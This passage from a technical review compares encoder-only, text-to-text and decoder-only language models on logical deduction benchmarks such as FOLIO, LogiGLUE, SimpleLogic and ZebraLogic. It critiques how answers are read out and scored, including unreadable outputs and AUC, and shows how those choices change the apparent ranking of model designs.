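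The smaller Llama's accuracy on NEITHER/NOR was 13.9%, about four standard errors below the 25% expected from guessing, so it was making a systematic mistake. On the wine question, it chose "NEITHER licensed restaurant NOR home kitchen", which rules out the most obvious place to buy wine. A model that ignored the negation and picked plausible answers would make this kind of error and score close to zero.

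Flan-T5 shows the same pattern before fine-tuning, with 64.3 on OR and 16.3 on NEITHER/NOR, so the misreading is not specific to decoder-only models. Without fine-tuning, DeBERTa's classification head was untrained, so the model was in effect guessing. Its score of 27.4 is higher because guessing scores better than a consistent misreading, not because the model understood better.

Solved examples did not correct the mistake. The smaller Llama's score fell from 13.1 to 5.3 with one NEITHER/NOR example in the prompt, and to 6.1 with three. Having the model write out its reasoning also lowered its score, from 13.1 to 8.2. The best prompted model in the study, a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash, scored 39.6.

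Junias and Pacheco also tested parts of the task separately. The smaller Llama judged the plausibility of single answers correctly 79.4% of the time. When a program applied the NEITHER/NOR rule to these judgments and picked an option, accuracy rose from 13.9% to 46.8%. Mishandling the operator therefore lowered the model's accuracy by at least 32.9 points. Fine-tuning raised accuracy to 89.6%, well above the program's result, so it must also have changed which answers the model treated as plausible.

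Some of that change probably did not come from better common sense. Human reviewers accepted the official answer to only 73.6% of the NEITHER/NOR questions. If the scores use the original labels, as seems likely, the fine-tuned Llama gave an official answer that reviewers had rejected on at least 16% of the questions (89.6 − 73.6). The minimum is 15.6% for Flan-T5 and 11.2% for DeBERTa. A model that had only learned to judge plausibility as people do would give rejected answers less often. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the plausible and the implausible answers, and the models may have learned to recognise differences in wording between them, a shortcut like those described earlier for synthetic rule problems.

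The models probably did not learn only to reverse their usual choice, because they scored highly on the mixed set, where answering correctly required identifying the operator in each option. But even a perfect score would not demonstrate deduction, because the questions test plausibility rather than validity.

### FOLIO, then and now

FOLIO is a better test of deduction because its conclusions follow, or fail to follow, from stated premises. The first six results in the table come from Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues, who created FOLIO and used its 226 test problems. The last four come from *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which used 203 problems, apparently the validation set.

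| Model | Parameters | FOLIO examples provided | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 340 million | 1,001 in training | 59.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 340 million | 1,001 in training | 62.1% |
| Flan-T5-large | 783 million | 1,001 in training | 65.9% |
| Llama | 13 billion | 8 in the prompt | 33.6% |
| Llama | 70 billion | 8 in the prompt | 44.0% |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 8 in the prompt | 64.2% |
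| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | none | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | none | 61.1% |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | none | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | none | 75.9% |

The older 70-billion-parameter Llama scored lower than every fine-tuned model and lower than a newer Llama about a ninth of its size that was given no solved examples. Pretraining and instruction tuning improved between the two generations, so the older result is weak evidence of what large decoder-only models can do. With solved examples in the prompt, DeepSeek R1 reached 81.8%.

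Neither study fine-tuned a Llama on FOLIO or tested an untrained BERT on it, so the gap cannot be split as it can for LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA. Other results give some idea of what the 1,001 examples contributed. People wrote some FOLIO problems from scratch, using Wikipedia articles for ideas, and the others by filling in logical templates.

| Model | Written from scratch | Written from templates |
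|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 60.7% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4, prompted | 75.4% | 53.1% |

On FOLIO, GPT-4 leads RoBERTa by 15 points on the Wikipedia-based problems and trails it by 10 on the template problems. Han and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa learned some of the templates' logical patterns in training, and that GPT-4 may have seen texts similar to the Wikipedia-based problems. The template problems also need longer chains of reasoning, on which GPT-4 did much worse. Which model does better on FOLIO therefore depends partly on the mix of problems.

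Fine-tuning on other logic problems helps much less. Zhou and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on two synthetic datasets. When the training solutions were in plain English, the model's accuracy rose from 31.7% to 67.5% on one dataset and from 64.6% to 99.6% on the other, but only from 54.7% to 57.1% on FOLIO. *Logical Phase Transitions* (2026) reports that several models, including one trained on FOLIO itself, did worse on FOLIO with written reasoning after training on formal logic data.

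Accuracy also depends on the prompt. Adding solved examples lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy from 54.7% to 46.5% but raised Qwen2.5's from 61.1% to 68.5%. This widened the gap between these two decoder-only models of similar size from 6.4 to 22 percentage points.

The highest recent scores come from systems that combine a language model with a symbolic solver. *Prove What You Can* (2026) reports an average of 88.4% across five models and a high of 89.0% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, checked the validation set by hand and corrected 17 answer labels (8.4%). A perfect reasoner would score about 92% against the original labels, so there may be little room for improvement, and small differences near the top could reflect errors in the data.

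### LogiGLUE and training on many logic datasets

In *Towards LOGIGLUE*, Luo, Kumbhar and colleagues (2023) collected 24 reasoning datasets, ten for training and fourteen for testing only. The datasets cover deduction, induction (generalising from cases) and abduction (finding the most likely explanation). The researchers trained Flan-T5-large on all ten training sets at once and called the result LogiT5.

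They report that LogiT5 beats single-task models by 30 to 60 points. That comparison uses models trained on one dataset and tested on all ten. A more useful baseline is a separate specialist for each dataset:

| Training of Flan-T5-large | Average on ten datasets | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each dataset | 79.5% | 66.7% |
| One model for all ten (LogiT5) | 80.9% | 74.0% |
| LogiT5, then each dataset separately | 81.3% | 72.1% |

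LogiT5 scores an average of 1.4 points higher than the specialist models, with the gain concentrated in a few datasets. On FOLIO, it gains 7.4 points, which corresponds to 15 more correct answers out of 204 (151 instead of 136). Small datasets like FOLIO probably benefit most because a thousand examples leave a model with a lot to learn from related tasks.

Luo and colleagues then compared LogiT5 with prompted models on the other fourteen datasets. They asked the prompted Llama 2 and GPT models to reason step by step, and tested the GPT models on a random fifth of the questions. These are some of the results, in percent:

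| Dataset | Flan-T5-large | LogiT5 | Llama 2, 7 billion | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLUTRR, family relationships | 15.8 | 100 | 8.6 | 9.0 |
| bAbI, deduction | 38.9 | 65.0 | 69.1 | 97.4 |
| PrOntoQA | 6.5 | 33.5 | 60.2 | 86.0 |
| BIG-Bench, logical deduction | 46.9 | 33.8 | 43.0 | 84.4 |

LogiT5 scored perfectly on CLUTRR, but its training data included a related dataset. On BIG-Bench's deduction problems, which had no related dataset in the training data, the extra training made Flan-T5 worse. Across the eight deductive datasets, LogiT5 averaged 56.7%, compared with 41.5% for Flan-T5, about half for Llama 2 and about three quarters for GPT-4. How LogiT5, with 783 million parameters, compares with GPT-4 depends heavily on the dataset, since it is 91 points ahead on CLUTRR and 52 points behind on PrOntoQA.

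### How a score depends on reading out the answer

Some of these differences may come from how testers turn a model's output into one of the permitted answers, rather than from reasoning. There are three common ways to do this.

A classification head always outputs one of the allowed labels, but its weights are new, so an encoder can't be tested this way without further training.

The second method compares option likelihoods. The tester computes how probable the model finds each permitted answer as a continuation of the prompt, and picks the most probable. For an answer *a* made up of tokens a₁ to aₙ, the score is

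log p(a) = Σ_t log p(a_t | prompt, a₁, …, a_{t−1})

This also always gives a valid answer, but longer answers tend to have lower scores, so some testers divide by *n*, which can change the result. Suppose one option has two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and another has four tokens with a probability of 0.6 each. The first has the higher total probability (0.25 against 0.13), but the second has the higher average per token. Single-letter options avoid this problem.

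With the third method, the model writes freely and a program searches the text for an answer. This is the only one of the three that leaves room for written reasoning, and the only one that can fail to find an answer. If a share *v* of the outputs is readable and a share *a* of those is correct, the tester can report several different scores. For *v* = 80%, *a* = 70% and three possible labels:

| Treatment of unreadable outputs | Formula | Score |
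|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | v × a | 56% |
| Replace them with random guesses | v × a + (1 − v)/3 | 63% |
| Leave them out | a | 70% |

The first and last rows differ by 14 points, which is more than many of the gaps that researchers attribute to architecture. Junias and Pacheco used the first rule. Except in runs with written reasoning, they limited the prompted models to three tokens and marked any output other than a letter from A to D as wrong.

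Failures to answer in the required format probably explain some extremely low scores. In *Are you Talking Logic to Me?*, Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Flan-T5 on versions of FOLIO and prompted three decoder-only models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. On a set of 301 problems with three labels, Llama 3.2 3B had F1 scores below 0.05, while always answering "true" would give a macro-F1 of about 0.19. The prompt asked for a single letter between special tags, and the model more likely failed to follow this format than chose the wrong label almost every time. Abi Akl and colleagues instead discuss the differences between models in terms of their pretraining data. Flan-T5-large scored 0.688 on a test portion of the same data, but it had learned the expected output format in training.

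Luo and colleagues found free-form answers from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 hard to grade, while Flan-T5 wrote its answers in a regular form. When they scored more leniently, using a database of related words to accept synonyms, Llama 2's results improved, although its reasoning had not changed. Clavié and colleagues left small decoder-only models out of their classification tests, partly because they often gave answers outside the permitted labels.

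### Prompting encoders with a blank

An encoder can also answer without a classification head by filling in a blank at the end of the prompt, as the instruction-tuned ModernBERT does. The tester chooses one token, called a verbalizer, for each answer. For the Batman problem, the prompt could end "Is Batman friendly? Answer: ___", and the tester would compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at the blank. This is the option-likelihood method with one-token answers, and it needs no new weights.

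Clavié and colleagues note that accuracy can vary a lot with the choice of verbalizers, even between words with similar meanings. Neutral letters such as "A" and "B" avoid this problem, but the model then has to link each letter to its option. An earlier method, UniMC, helps by changing the attention mask so that each letter can draw only on its own option. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, UniMC scored 18.8% and Clavié's instruction-tuned ModernBERT scored 17.2%, both closer to chance than to a perfect score.

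The encoder's pretraining matters more than its size. Clavié and colleagues gave three encoders of roughly similar size the same instruction tuning and tested them on MMLU by having them fill in a blank with the answer. ModernBERT scored 43.1%, a second modern encoder with less varied training text scored 36.7%, and RoBERTa-large, from 2019, scored 33.1%. RoBERTa is almost competitive with ModernBERT when both have a fine-tuned classification head, so a prompted comparison that used only an old encoder would understate what encoders can do.

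After fine-tuning, a model that answers by filling in a blank does about as well as one with a classification head. ModernBERT scored 91.0% on MNLI with the blank and 90.8% with the head, and its averages over seven tasks were 84.7% and 84.4%. Researchers can therefore use the blank both before and after fine-tuning, so that the two results don't also differ in how the model gives its answer.

Encoders can also learn from solved examples in the prompt. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) showed that DeBERTa can do this without fine-tuning. According to Clavié and colleagues, this ability appears only in models with at least 900 million parameters, far more than BERT-base has.

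A third way is to treat the problem as sentence inference. MNLI's three labels correspond to FOLIO's "true", "false" and "unknown", so a model trained on MNLI could answer FOLIO questions without training on any FOLIO examples. It would still have been trained on a related task, unlike a purely prompted model.

### A fair procedure

A fair comparison would test every model both before and after fine-tuning. With one model of each design, that gives six scores, and the difference between designs can be separated from the effect of training, as with Llama and DeBERTa above. Beyond matching the models on size and pretraining as far as possible, it would need to fix several details:

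- **Training:** every model gets the same examples and a comparable search for good settings, since a learning rate that suits one design may not suit another.
- **Input:** every model sees the same premises and all the options together, with the same solved examples, if any. The order of the options varies, so that a preference for one letter cannot raise the score.
- **Read-out:** the tester compares the probabilities of the same answer letters, at the blank for an encoder, at the first output token for a text-to-text model and at the next token for a decoder-only model.
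- **Failures:** if models write free text, the report gives the share of unreadable outputs as well as the accuracy.
- **Test data:** some test problems come from a different source than the training problems, because a high score on familiar problems may reflect templates or wording.

Generative models need to be scored both with and without written reasoning. An encoder that fills one blank cannot write out its reasoning, but forbidding written reasoning would handicap text-to-text and decoder-only models, and few users would impose that restriction. The difference between the two scores would show how much of a generative model's lead comes from the written steps.

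## The three kinds of model fine-tuned on the same deduction problems

In December 2025, Roy and colleagues fine-tuned an encoder-only model, two text-to-text models and a decoder-only model on the same rule problems. Their results only weakly support their conclusion that this kind of reasoning favours encoders. When the problems use ordinary words, the four models score within five points of each other and the encoder-only model comes last. It leads when random characters replace the words, but part of this lead depends on how the study counted unreadable answers. A second study trained small models of all three designs from scratch and found that the way a model encodes token positions mattered far more than whether it was encoder-only or decoder-only.

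### Four models, one training set

The problems follow the SimpleLogic format of facts, if-then rules and a true-or-false query. The training set has 40,000 problems, 5,000 for each proof depth from 0 to 7. The two test sets have 300 problems for each depth from 0 to 11, so a third of the test problems are deeper than any in training. One test set uses ordinary words such as "kind", and the other replaces these words with random strings, as in "Batman is a#d}". The training problems contain no such strings. A model that has learned the logic should do equally well on both test sets, because the choice of words doesn't affect whether a conclusion follows from the facts and rules.

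To make the shortcuts described earlier harder to use, Roy and colleagues built false problems that lacked a premise, included extra chains of rules unrelated to the query, or had a condition replaced with a similar word.

The results concern deduction from if-then rules. The paper's title refers to causal reasoning, on the grounds that causal judgments rest on implications, but the problems contain no interventions or counterfactuals. A rule such as "kind and generous implies helpful" works the same way whether or not kindness causes anything.

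| Model | Design | Parameters | Accuracy, words | Accuracy, random characters | AUC, words | AUC, random characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | encoder-only | 110 million | 71% | 61% | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| BART-base | text-to-text | 139 million | 74% | 55% | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Flan-T5-base | text-to-text | 250 million | 76% | 54% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | decoder-only | 1.7 billion | 73% | 53% | 0.50 | 0.60 |

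(AUC measures how well a model ranks true problems above false ones, and is explained below.)

At depth 0 the query is one of the facts, so every answer is "true". A model that always answered "true" would therefore score 53% overall with words and 54% with random characters. By accuracy, only BERT clearly beats this baseline on random characters. With 3,600 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the one-point gap between BART and Qwen is within sampling error. The five-point gap between Flan-T5 and BERT is too large to be sampling error, though a second training run might change it.

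### Accuracy by proof depth

Roy and colleagues write that the encoders' advantage grows as the proofs get deeper. Their results by depth, averaged here over the depths that training covered and those it did not, show something else:

| Model | Words, depths 0–7 | Words, depths 8–11 | Random characters, depths 0–7 | Random characters, depths 8–11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 78.3% | 56.7% | 65.7% | 51.7% |
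| BART-base | 79.6% | 62.7% | 57.1% | 50.3% |
| Flan-T5-base | 85.0% | 57.7% | 61.5% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 57.8% | 55.5% | 47.5% |

On the deeper problems written in words, BART has the highest accuracy and BERT the lowest. BART's result is some evidence for the text-to-text design, but Flan-T5 has the same design and does no better than Qwen, a decoder-only model. On problems written in random characters, BERT has the highest accuracy at the depths that training covered, but it is close to guessing on deeper ones.

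With words, BERT gets 65% of the depth-1 problems right and 80% of the depth-6 problems, although a model that applied the rules step by step would do best on the short proofs. At depth 1 it recognises only 35% of the false problems. It probably relies on features of the text that suit some depths better than others.

### A short training run

BERT can learn SimpleLogic problems much better than this. Zhang and colleagues' BERT-base scored above 95% at every depth up to 6 on familiar problems, after training on several hundred thousand examples. In *Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models*, Pirozelli, José and colleagues (2023) reached 92.3% with the same model using only 11,341 SimpleLogic problems, but made up to fifty passes over them. Roy and colleagues made three passes over their training set with eight problems per step, for a total of about 15,000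 steps. Their BERT may have had too little training, or their false problems may have removed shortcuts that helped BERT in the other studies. If training was too short, the experiment mainly measures how quickly each model learns a new task.

The researchers used the same learning rate for all four models, though a rate that suits a model of 110 million parameters may not suit one fifteen times larger. They trained the models on the proof as well as the final label. Writing a proof before the label can help a model that generates text, but a classification head cannot write one, and the paper does not explain how BERT learned from the proofs.

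The training loss fell to about 0.15 for the two text-to-text models and 0.5 for BERT and Qwen. Roy and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign of better generalisation, but training loss measures how well a model fits its training data. A loss over a single label is also not comparable with a loss over the tokens of a proof.

### Answers that were neither true nor false

The published tables give precision and recall for each label. For the label "true", recall is the share of true problems that a model labelled "true", and precision is the share of its "true" answers that were correct. Together they show how many answers of each kind a model gave. At depth 11 with random characters, for example, Flan-T5 answered "false" to 49 of the 300 problems and "true" to 162, so the other 89 outputs were neither.

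Over the whole random-character test, nearly a fifth of Flan-T5's outputs were unreadable in this way, and the accuracy figures count them as wrong. For Qwen the share was about 8% on both tests. BERT always gave one of the two labels. Replacing the unreadable outputs with random guesses changes the order of the models:

| Model | Words, as published | Words, with guesses | Random characters, as published | Random characters, with guesses |
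|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 71.1% | 71.1% | 61.0% | 61.0% |
| BART-base | 74.0% | 74.0% | 54.8% | 55.1% |
| Flan-T5-base | 75.9% | 75.9% | 53.6% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 73.3% | 77.5% | 52.8% | 56.7% |

The decoder-only model now scores highest with words, and Flan-T5 scores highest with random characters. BERT still leads Qwen by about four points on random characters, half the published gap. The published figures are fair for someone who needs a usable answer, since an unreadable output is a failure for that purpose. But when an odd string in the prompt makes a model produce an odd string in its answer, we learn little about whether the model can combine premises.

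Tokenizers may explain part of the difficulty. The four models split a string such as "a#d}" differently, and any character missing from a model's vocabulary becomes an "unknown" token. Two different properties could then be turned into the same tokens, which would make some problems unsolvable.

### What AUC measures

To compute AUC (area under the curve), a tester needs a number from the model for each problem, such as the probability of "true". AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true problem gets a higher number than a randomly chosen false one:

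AUC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

where s⁺ is the number for the true problem and s⁻ the number for the false one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and random numbers give 0.5. Suppose a model gives two true problems 0.9 and 0.8, and two false problems 0.7 and 0.6. Its AUC is 1, because every true problem ranks above every false one. If it answers "true" whenever the number exceeds 0.5, however, its accuracy is only 50%. AUC therefore measures what a model can distinguish, regardless of where it draws the line.

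BERT has the best AUC with words (0.76) but the worst accuracy because it labels too many false problems as true. It labels 89% of the true problems correctly but only 51% of the false ones. A different threshold would probably raise its accuracy.

Qwen's AUC of 0.50 with words is harder to accept, because Qwen labelled 75% of the false problems and 72% of the true ones correctly. If the labels and the AUC came from the same scores, every true problem labelled "true" would rank above every false problem labelled "false". Those pairs make up 54% (0.75 × 0.72) of all pairs of one true and one false problem, so the AUC would be at least 0.54. The AUC must therefore come from different scores, and the paper does not say how it obtained them from models that write text.

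Computing AUC from the labels themselves, with "true" as 1 and "false" as 0, gives a rough check. The result is the average of the two recalls, which is 0.75 for Flan-T5, 0.74 for BART, 0.73 for Qwen and 0.70 for BERT. The published AUCs with words are lower than these values for the three text-writing models and higher for BERT, so they are poor evidence that BERT is better at the task. On random characters, even the published AUCs of Qwen and BERT are tied at 0.60, although Qwen labels almost everything false and BERT labels almost everything true.

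Roy and colleagues use AUC to measure statistical significance. AUC measures the size of an effect, not whether a difference between two models could be due to chance. To test that, they would need confidence intervals or repeated runs.

### The untuned models

Without fine-tuning, the small models mostly repeated one label or gave no readable label at all. Larger prompted models did as follows:

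| Model | Written reasoning | Words | Random characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | yes | 93% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 64% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | no | 47% | 53% |

Five solved examples in the prompt changed accuracy by about half a point on average, and an automatic search for a better prompt raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by about one or two points. The reasoning models could write up to 5,000 tokens, while the others were limited to 128 and asked for only the label. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 94% at depth 1 to 49% at depth 11 with words, while GPT-5's stayed above 99% at every depth. If GPT-5 is a decoder-only model, its result contradicts any claim that such models cannot do this task.

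Claude's results by depth suggest that its drop from 93% to 65% has a technical cause, rather than a dependence on familiar words. Claude scored only 44.5% at depth 0, which needs no deduction, and recognised between 36% and 54% of the true problems at every other depth. Failed calls would produce this pattern, because Roy and colleagues recorded them as "false", which counts as an error every time at depth 0.

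The untuned Qwen3 result is also unclear. The main text reports a score of 65% with words for Qwen3-1.7B, but the appendix lists the same score for "Qwen3-17B", a size that does not exist in the Qwen3 series. The paper also reports that only 5.8% of the untuned Qwen3-1.7B's outputs with words were readable. Even if all the unreadable outputs counted as "false", the model could not have scored much above 52%.

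### Speed and the case for small encoders

The practical argument for encoders is better supported, because small fine-tuned models are clearly faster to run. Fine-tuned BERT needed about 10 minutes for a test set and BART about 6, on a single graphics card. Qwen needed 4.9 hours on the same type of card, and GPT-5 took about 90 hours through OpenAI's service. However, 71% accuracy on true-or-false questions is of little practical use, and a short forward-chaining program would solve all of these problems exactly.

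The experiment does not show that the remaining differences come from design. Qwen is much larger than BERT and had far more pretraining text. Flan-T5 had instruction tuning that included reasoning tasks, while BERT and BART had no instruction tuning. BERT and BART also encode token positions differently from Flan-T5 and Qwen, which mattered in another study described below. Qwen3-1.7B is the only decoder-only model in the fine-tuned comparison, so its own weaknesses cannot be separated from those of the decoder-only design.

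### The curvature analysis

Roy and colleagues also examined the fine-tuned models' hidden vectors, using a method that Yufa Zhou and colleagues published in 2025. The method treats each reasoning step as a movement of these vectors, so a series of steps traces a path, and curvature describes how sharply the path turns. If the curvature is similar at different proof depths, Roy and colleagues infer that the model applies the same internal procedure at each depth. Between depths 6 and 11, BERT's curvature was the most similar, followed by that of Flan-T5, BART and Qwen. Roy and colleagues call this mechanistic evidence that encoders help to preserve logical structure.

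The ranking fits the paper's hypothesis but not its accuracy results. On the deepest problems with words, BART was the most accurate model and BERT the least. Similar curvature could also come from giving most problems the same answer, as BERT did when it answered "true" to 73% of the problems at depths 8 to 11. The four models also differ in size and pretraining, so a stronger test would change the attention mask within one model and check whether curvature and accuracy change together.

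### First-order queries from scratch

The best way to control for pretraining is to train models from scratch. In *Enhancing Transformers for Generalizable First-Order Logical Entailment*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with small three-layer transformers, all trained on the same data. The encoder has about 15 million parameters.

Their task uses knowledge graphs, which are large collections of facts such as "Basel is in Switzerland". The model receives a formal query, such as one for all people born in a Swiss city, and ranks every entity in the graph as a possible answer. The input doesn't include the facts, so the model has to store them in its weights during training. The researchers trained models on 23 types of query and also tested them on 32 new types that combine familiar parts in new ways. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, where a correct answer earns 1 if the model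 ranks it first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third, and so on.

They also varied how the model represents word order. With absolute position encoding, each token carries a marker for its place in the sequence. With relative encoding, attention depends on the distance between two tokens. The table shows averages over three knowledge graphs, in percent, for answers that follow from facts in the training data:

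| Design | Position encoding | Familiar query types | New query types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-only | absolute | 56.7 | 22.8 |
| Decoder-only | absolute | 56.2 | 24.7 |
| Encoder-only | relative | 57.0 | 41.0 |
| Text-to-text | relative | 50.0 | 38.1 |

With absolute encoding, the encoder-only and decoder-only models perform about equally on familiar query types. On new ones, the decoder-only model scores 1.1 to 2.5 points higher on all three graphs. Switching the encoder-only model to relative encoding adds 18 points on new query types, about ten times the difference between the two models.

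Zheng and colleagues conclude that the encoder-only model with relative encoding is the best overall. But they did not test a decoder-only model with relative encoding, so it is unclear whether one would have done as well. The text-to-text model had relative encoding and scored lower than the encoder-only model, although their scores were close (16.4 and 16.9) on new query types whose answers required facts missing from training. Roy and colleagues fairly summarize this study as finding comparable performance for encoder-based and decoder-only models.

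In another test relevant to premise order, the researchers reversed the parts of five types of query, which leaves the meaning unchanged. The encoder's score fell from 54.1 to 27.8 with absolute position encoding but barely changed with relative encoding (54.3 and 54.5). Both versions use two-way attention, so two-way attention alone does not make a model robust to reordering. Position encoding could also cause some of the order effects that researchers attribute to one-way attention. However, current decoder-only models mostly use rotary encoding, which captures relative distance and did about as well as relative encoding in this study.

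The main limitation is that the premises are in the model's weights and the input contains only a short query, whereas the argument for two-way attention is about combining statements scattered over the input.

### Differences between encoders

Roy and colleagues used one encoder-only model, and Pirozelli and colleagues show how much that choice can matter. They fine-tuned 21 models, which they class as encoder-only, on four logic datasets. LogicNLI, the one new to this account, uses partly synthetic problems in full first-order logic with four possible labels, including "paradox" for premises that imply both a statement and its opposite. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

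| Model | FOLIO | LogicNLI | RuleTaker | SimpleLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 52.5 | 48.8 | 98.9 | 92.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 64.7 | 72.7 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| DeBERTa-large | 64.7 | 84.7 | 100.0 | 93.7 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 56.9 | 93.9 | 99.9 | 92.2 |
| DeBERTa-xxlarge | 71.6 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Most common label | 35.3 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

On LogicNLI, ALBERT-xxlarge scored 45 points higher than BERT-base, a far larger gap than any between the fine-tuned models of Roy and colleagues. BERT-base was one of the weaker encoders on this dataset, so a newer encoder might have strengthened their case. On SimpleLogic, which is closest to their problems, the choice of model made little difference, and all the models scored between 90% and 94% apart from two failed runs.

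ALBERT reuses the same weights in every layer, much like the looped models described earlier. Its high score on LogicNLI fits the idea that repeating a layer helps with reasoning. But its vectors are also much wider than BERT's, and it did poorly on FOLIO.

The largest DeBERTa was the best model on FOLIO but did no better than guessing on the other three datasets. It probably failed to train on those, even though the researchers tried two learning rates. Unsuitable training settings can easily make a large model look incapable of a task, and this may also have happened with Qwen in the other study.

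### Transfer between logic datasets

Pirozelli and colleagues then asked whether success on one dataset reflects a general ability. They took copies of RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on one dataset, froze all their layers, and trained only a small new classification head on another dataset. If the frozen layers had learned to reason in general, the new head should have been able to use their output. Accuracies are again in percent:

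| Earlier fine-tuning of the frozen model | FOLIO | LogicNLI | RuleTaker | SimpleLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9 | 25.5 | 50.0 | 61.2 |
| LogicNLI | 36.6 | 68.0 | 69.4 | 62.1 |
| RuleTaker | 40.3 | 36.0 | 99.4 | 62.9 |
| SimpleLogic | 32.9 | 25.4 | 51.0 | 92.4 |

The model trained on SimpleLogic gained almost nothing on the other datasets. It scored only 51% on RuleTaker, even though both datasets consist mainly of if-then rules with several conditions. Training on LogicNLI helped more, raising the RuleTaker score from 50.0% to 69.4%, perhaps because LogicNLI's language and logic are more varied.

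Freezing the layers makes this a strict test, because a model might have learned something useful that a small head cannot extract. Full fine-tuning on the second dataset might also have gone faster than usual. Even so, the results agree with those of Schlegel and colleagues, whose models learned patterns specific to one problem generator. The results also limit what higher accuracy on SimpleLogic-type problems can show about the three designs. An encoder may beat a decoder on one dataset because it learns that dataset's patterns faster. Pirozelli and colleagues did not test decoder-only models, which might transfer better or worse.

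### A richer logic with more training data

Poulis, Tsalapati and Koubarakis (2023), in *Transformers in the Service of Description Logic-based Contexts*, report much better results for an encoder. Description logics are formal languages for defining concepts, and the one they used can express sentences such as "All people that admire someone furry are smart" or conditions such as "loves at least three people that are smart". They generated 384,000 questions with the answers true, false and unknown. A fine-tuned DeBERTa averaged 97.5% and reached 99.7% on the longest sentences and deepest problems. (They define depth as the number of rules and facts a conclusion needs, so their figures do not correspond to proof depth here.)

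Unlike BERT on SimpleLogic, DeBERTa also kept its accuracy when the researchers changed the probabilities in the problem generator. Replacing the vocabulary with symbols made no difference, whereas random characters lowered the accuracy of Roy and colleagues' BERT by ten points. The newer encoder, the larger dataset or the choice of symbols could explain the contrast. But DeBERTa's accuracy fell considerably when the researchers rewrote the sentences to resemble formal description logic, so it still depended on the style of the text.

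The study also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which improved significantly with up to nine solved examples in the prompt. The results show that an encoder can learn a fairly expressive logic from enough examples, but they don't show how a decoder-only model would do with the same training.

### The comparisons side by side

No 2026 study appears to have repeated Roy and colleagues' experiment with several decoder-only models, or with models of equal size. The table lists their study alongside the other comparisons of designs covered so far. Only the first four tasks are close to deduction, and the second of these does not include the facts in the input.

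| Study | Task | Held equal | Left different | Direction of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues | if-then rules | training problems, number of passes, learning rate | size, pretraining, tokenizer, position encoding, form of answer | no clear winner with words; encoder-only ahead of Qwen and BART on random characters |
| Zheng and colleagues | queries over stored facts | training data, no pretraining, three layers | position encoding | encoder-only and decoder-only about equal; relative encoding much better than absolute |
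| Poulis and colleagues | description logic | type of problem | size, pretraining, fine-tuning against prompting | none between designs |
| Ewer and colleagues | family relationships (CLUTRR) | pretraining text, fine-tuning examples | computation per token | encoder-only slightly ahead |
| Weller and colleagues | sentence inference, general tests | size, text, most of the recipe | attention mask and training task change together | encoder-only for choosing a label, decoder-only for writing |
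| Junias and Pacheco | plausibility with AND, OR, NEITHER/NOR | fine-tuning questions | size, pretraining, presentation of options | Flan-T5 and Llama about level, DeBERTa behind |
| Wang and colleagues (2022) | mixed language tests | pretraining tokens, instruction tuning | text-to-text has over twice the parameters | decoder-only before tuning, text-to-text with masked pretraining after |
| Zhang, Cheng and colleagues | mixed tests | parameters, text, instruction tuning | computation, number of predictions in training | about equal after tuning; two-way attention helps decoder-only models |
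| Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues | mixed tests, including BIG-Bench Hard | computation per answer, starting weights | parameters, extra pretraining | text-to-text |

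## Size within one model family, with and without written reasoning

The effect of size is easier to isolate than the effect of design because developers often release one design in many sizes. In decoder-only families, larger models usually score higher on logic tests, but most of the gain is on the easier problems. Long written reasoning can matter more than size. On one set of logic puzzles, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters solves 63% when it reasons at length, while one with 235 billion parameters solves 38% with reasoning switched off.

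### Logic puzzles by difficulty

Lin and colleagues sorted the 1,000 ZebraLogic puzzles into four groups by the number of possible grids. They gave every model one solved example and asked for some reasoning along with the solution. These are the percentages that three Llama 3.1 models solved:

| Possible grids | Puzzles | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 320 | 39.4 | 67.8 | 81.3 |
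| 1,000 to 1 million | 280 | 0.7 | 10.4 | 22.5 |
| 1 million to 10 billion | 200 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Over 10 billion | 200 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All | 1,000 | 12.8 | 24.9 | 32.6 |

A fiftyfold increase in size adds 19.8 points overall, and about two thirds of that comes from the easiest group. In the two hardest groups, the largest model solved 3 of 400 puzzles. Lin and colleagues also measured difficulty by how often a standard solver hit a contradiction and had to withdraw an assumption. Puzzles without such conflicts usually need only direct deduction (forward chaining). Most models failed once a puzzle caused more than about 20 conflicts, so size seems to help more with direct deduction than with trial and error.

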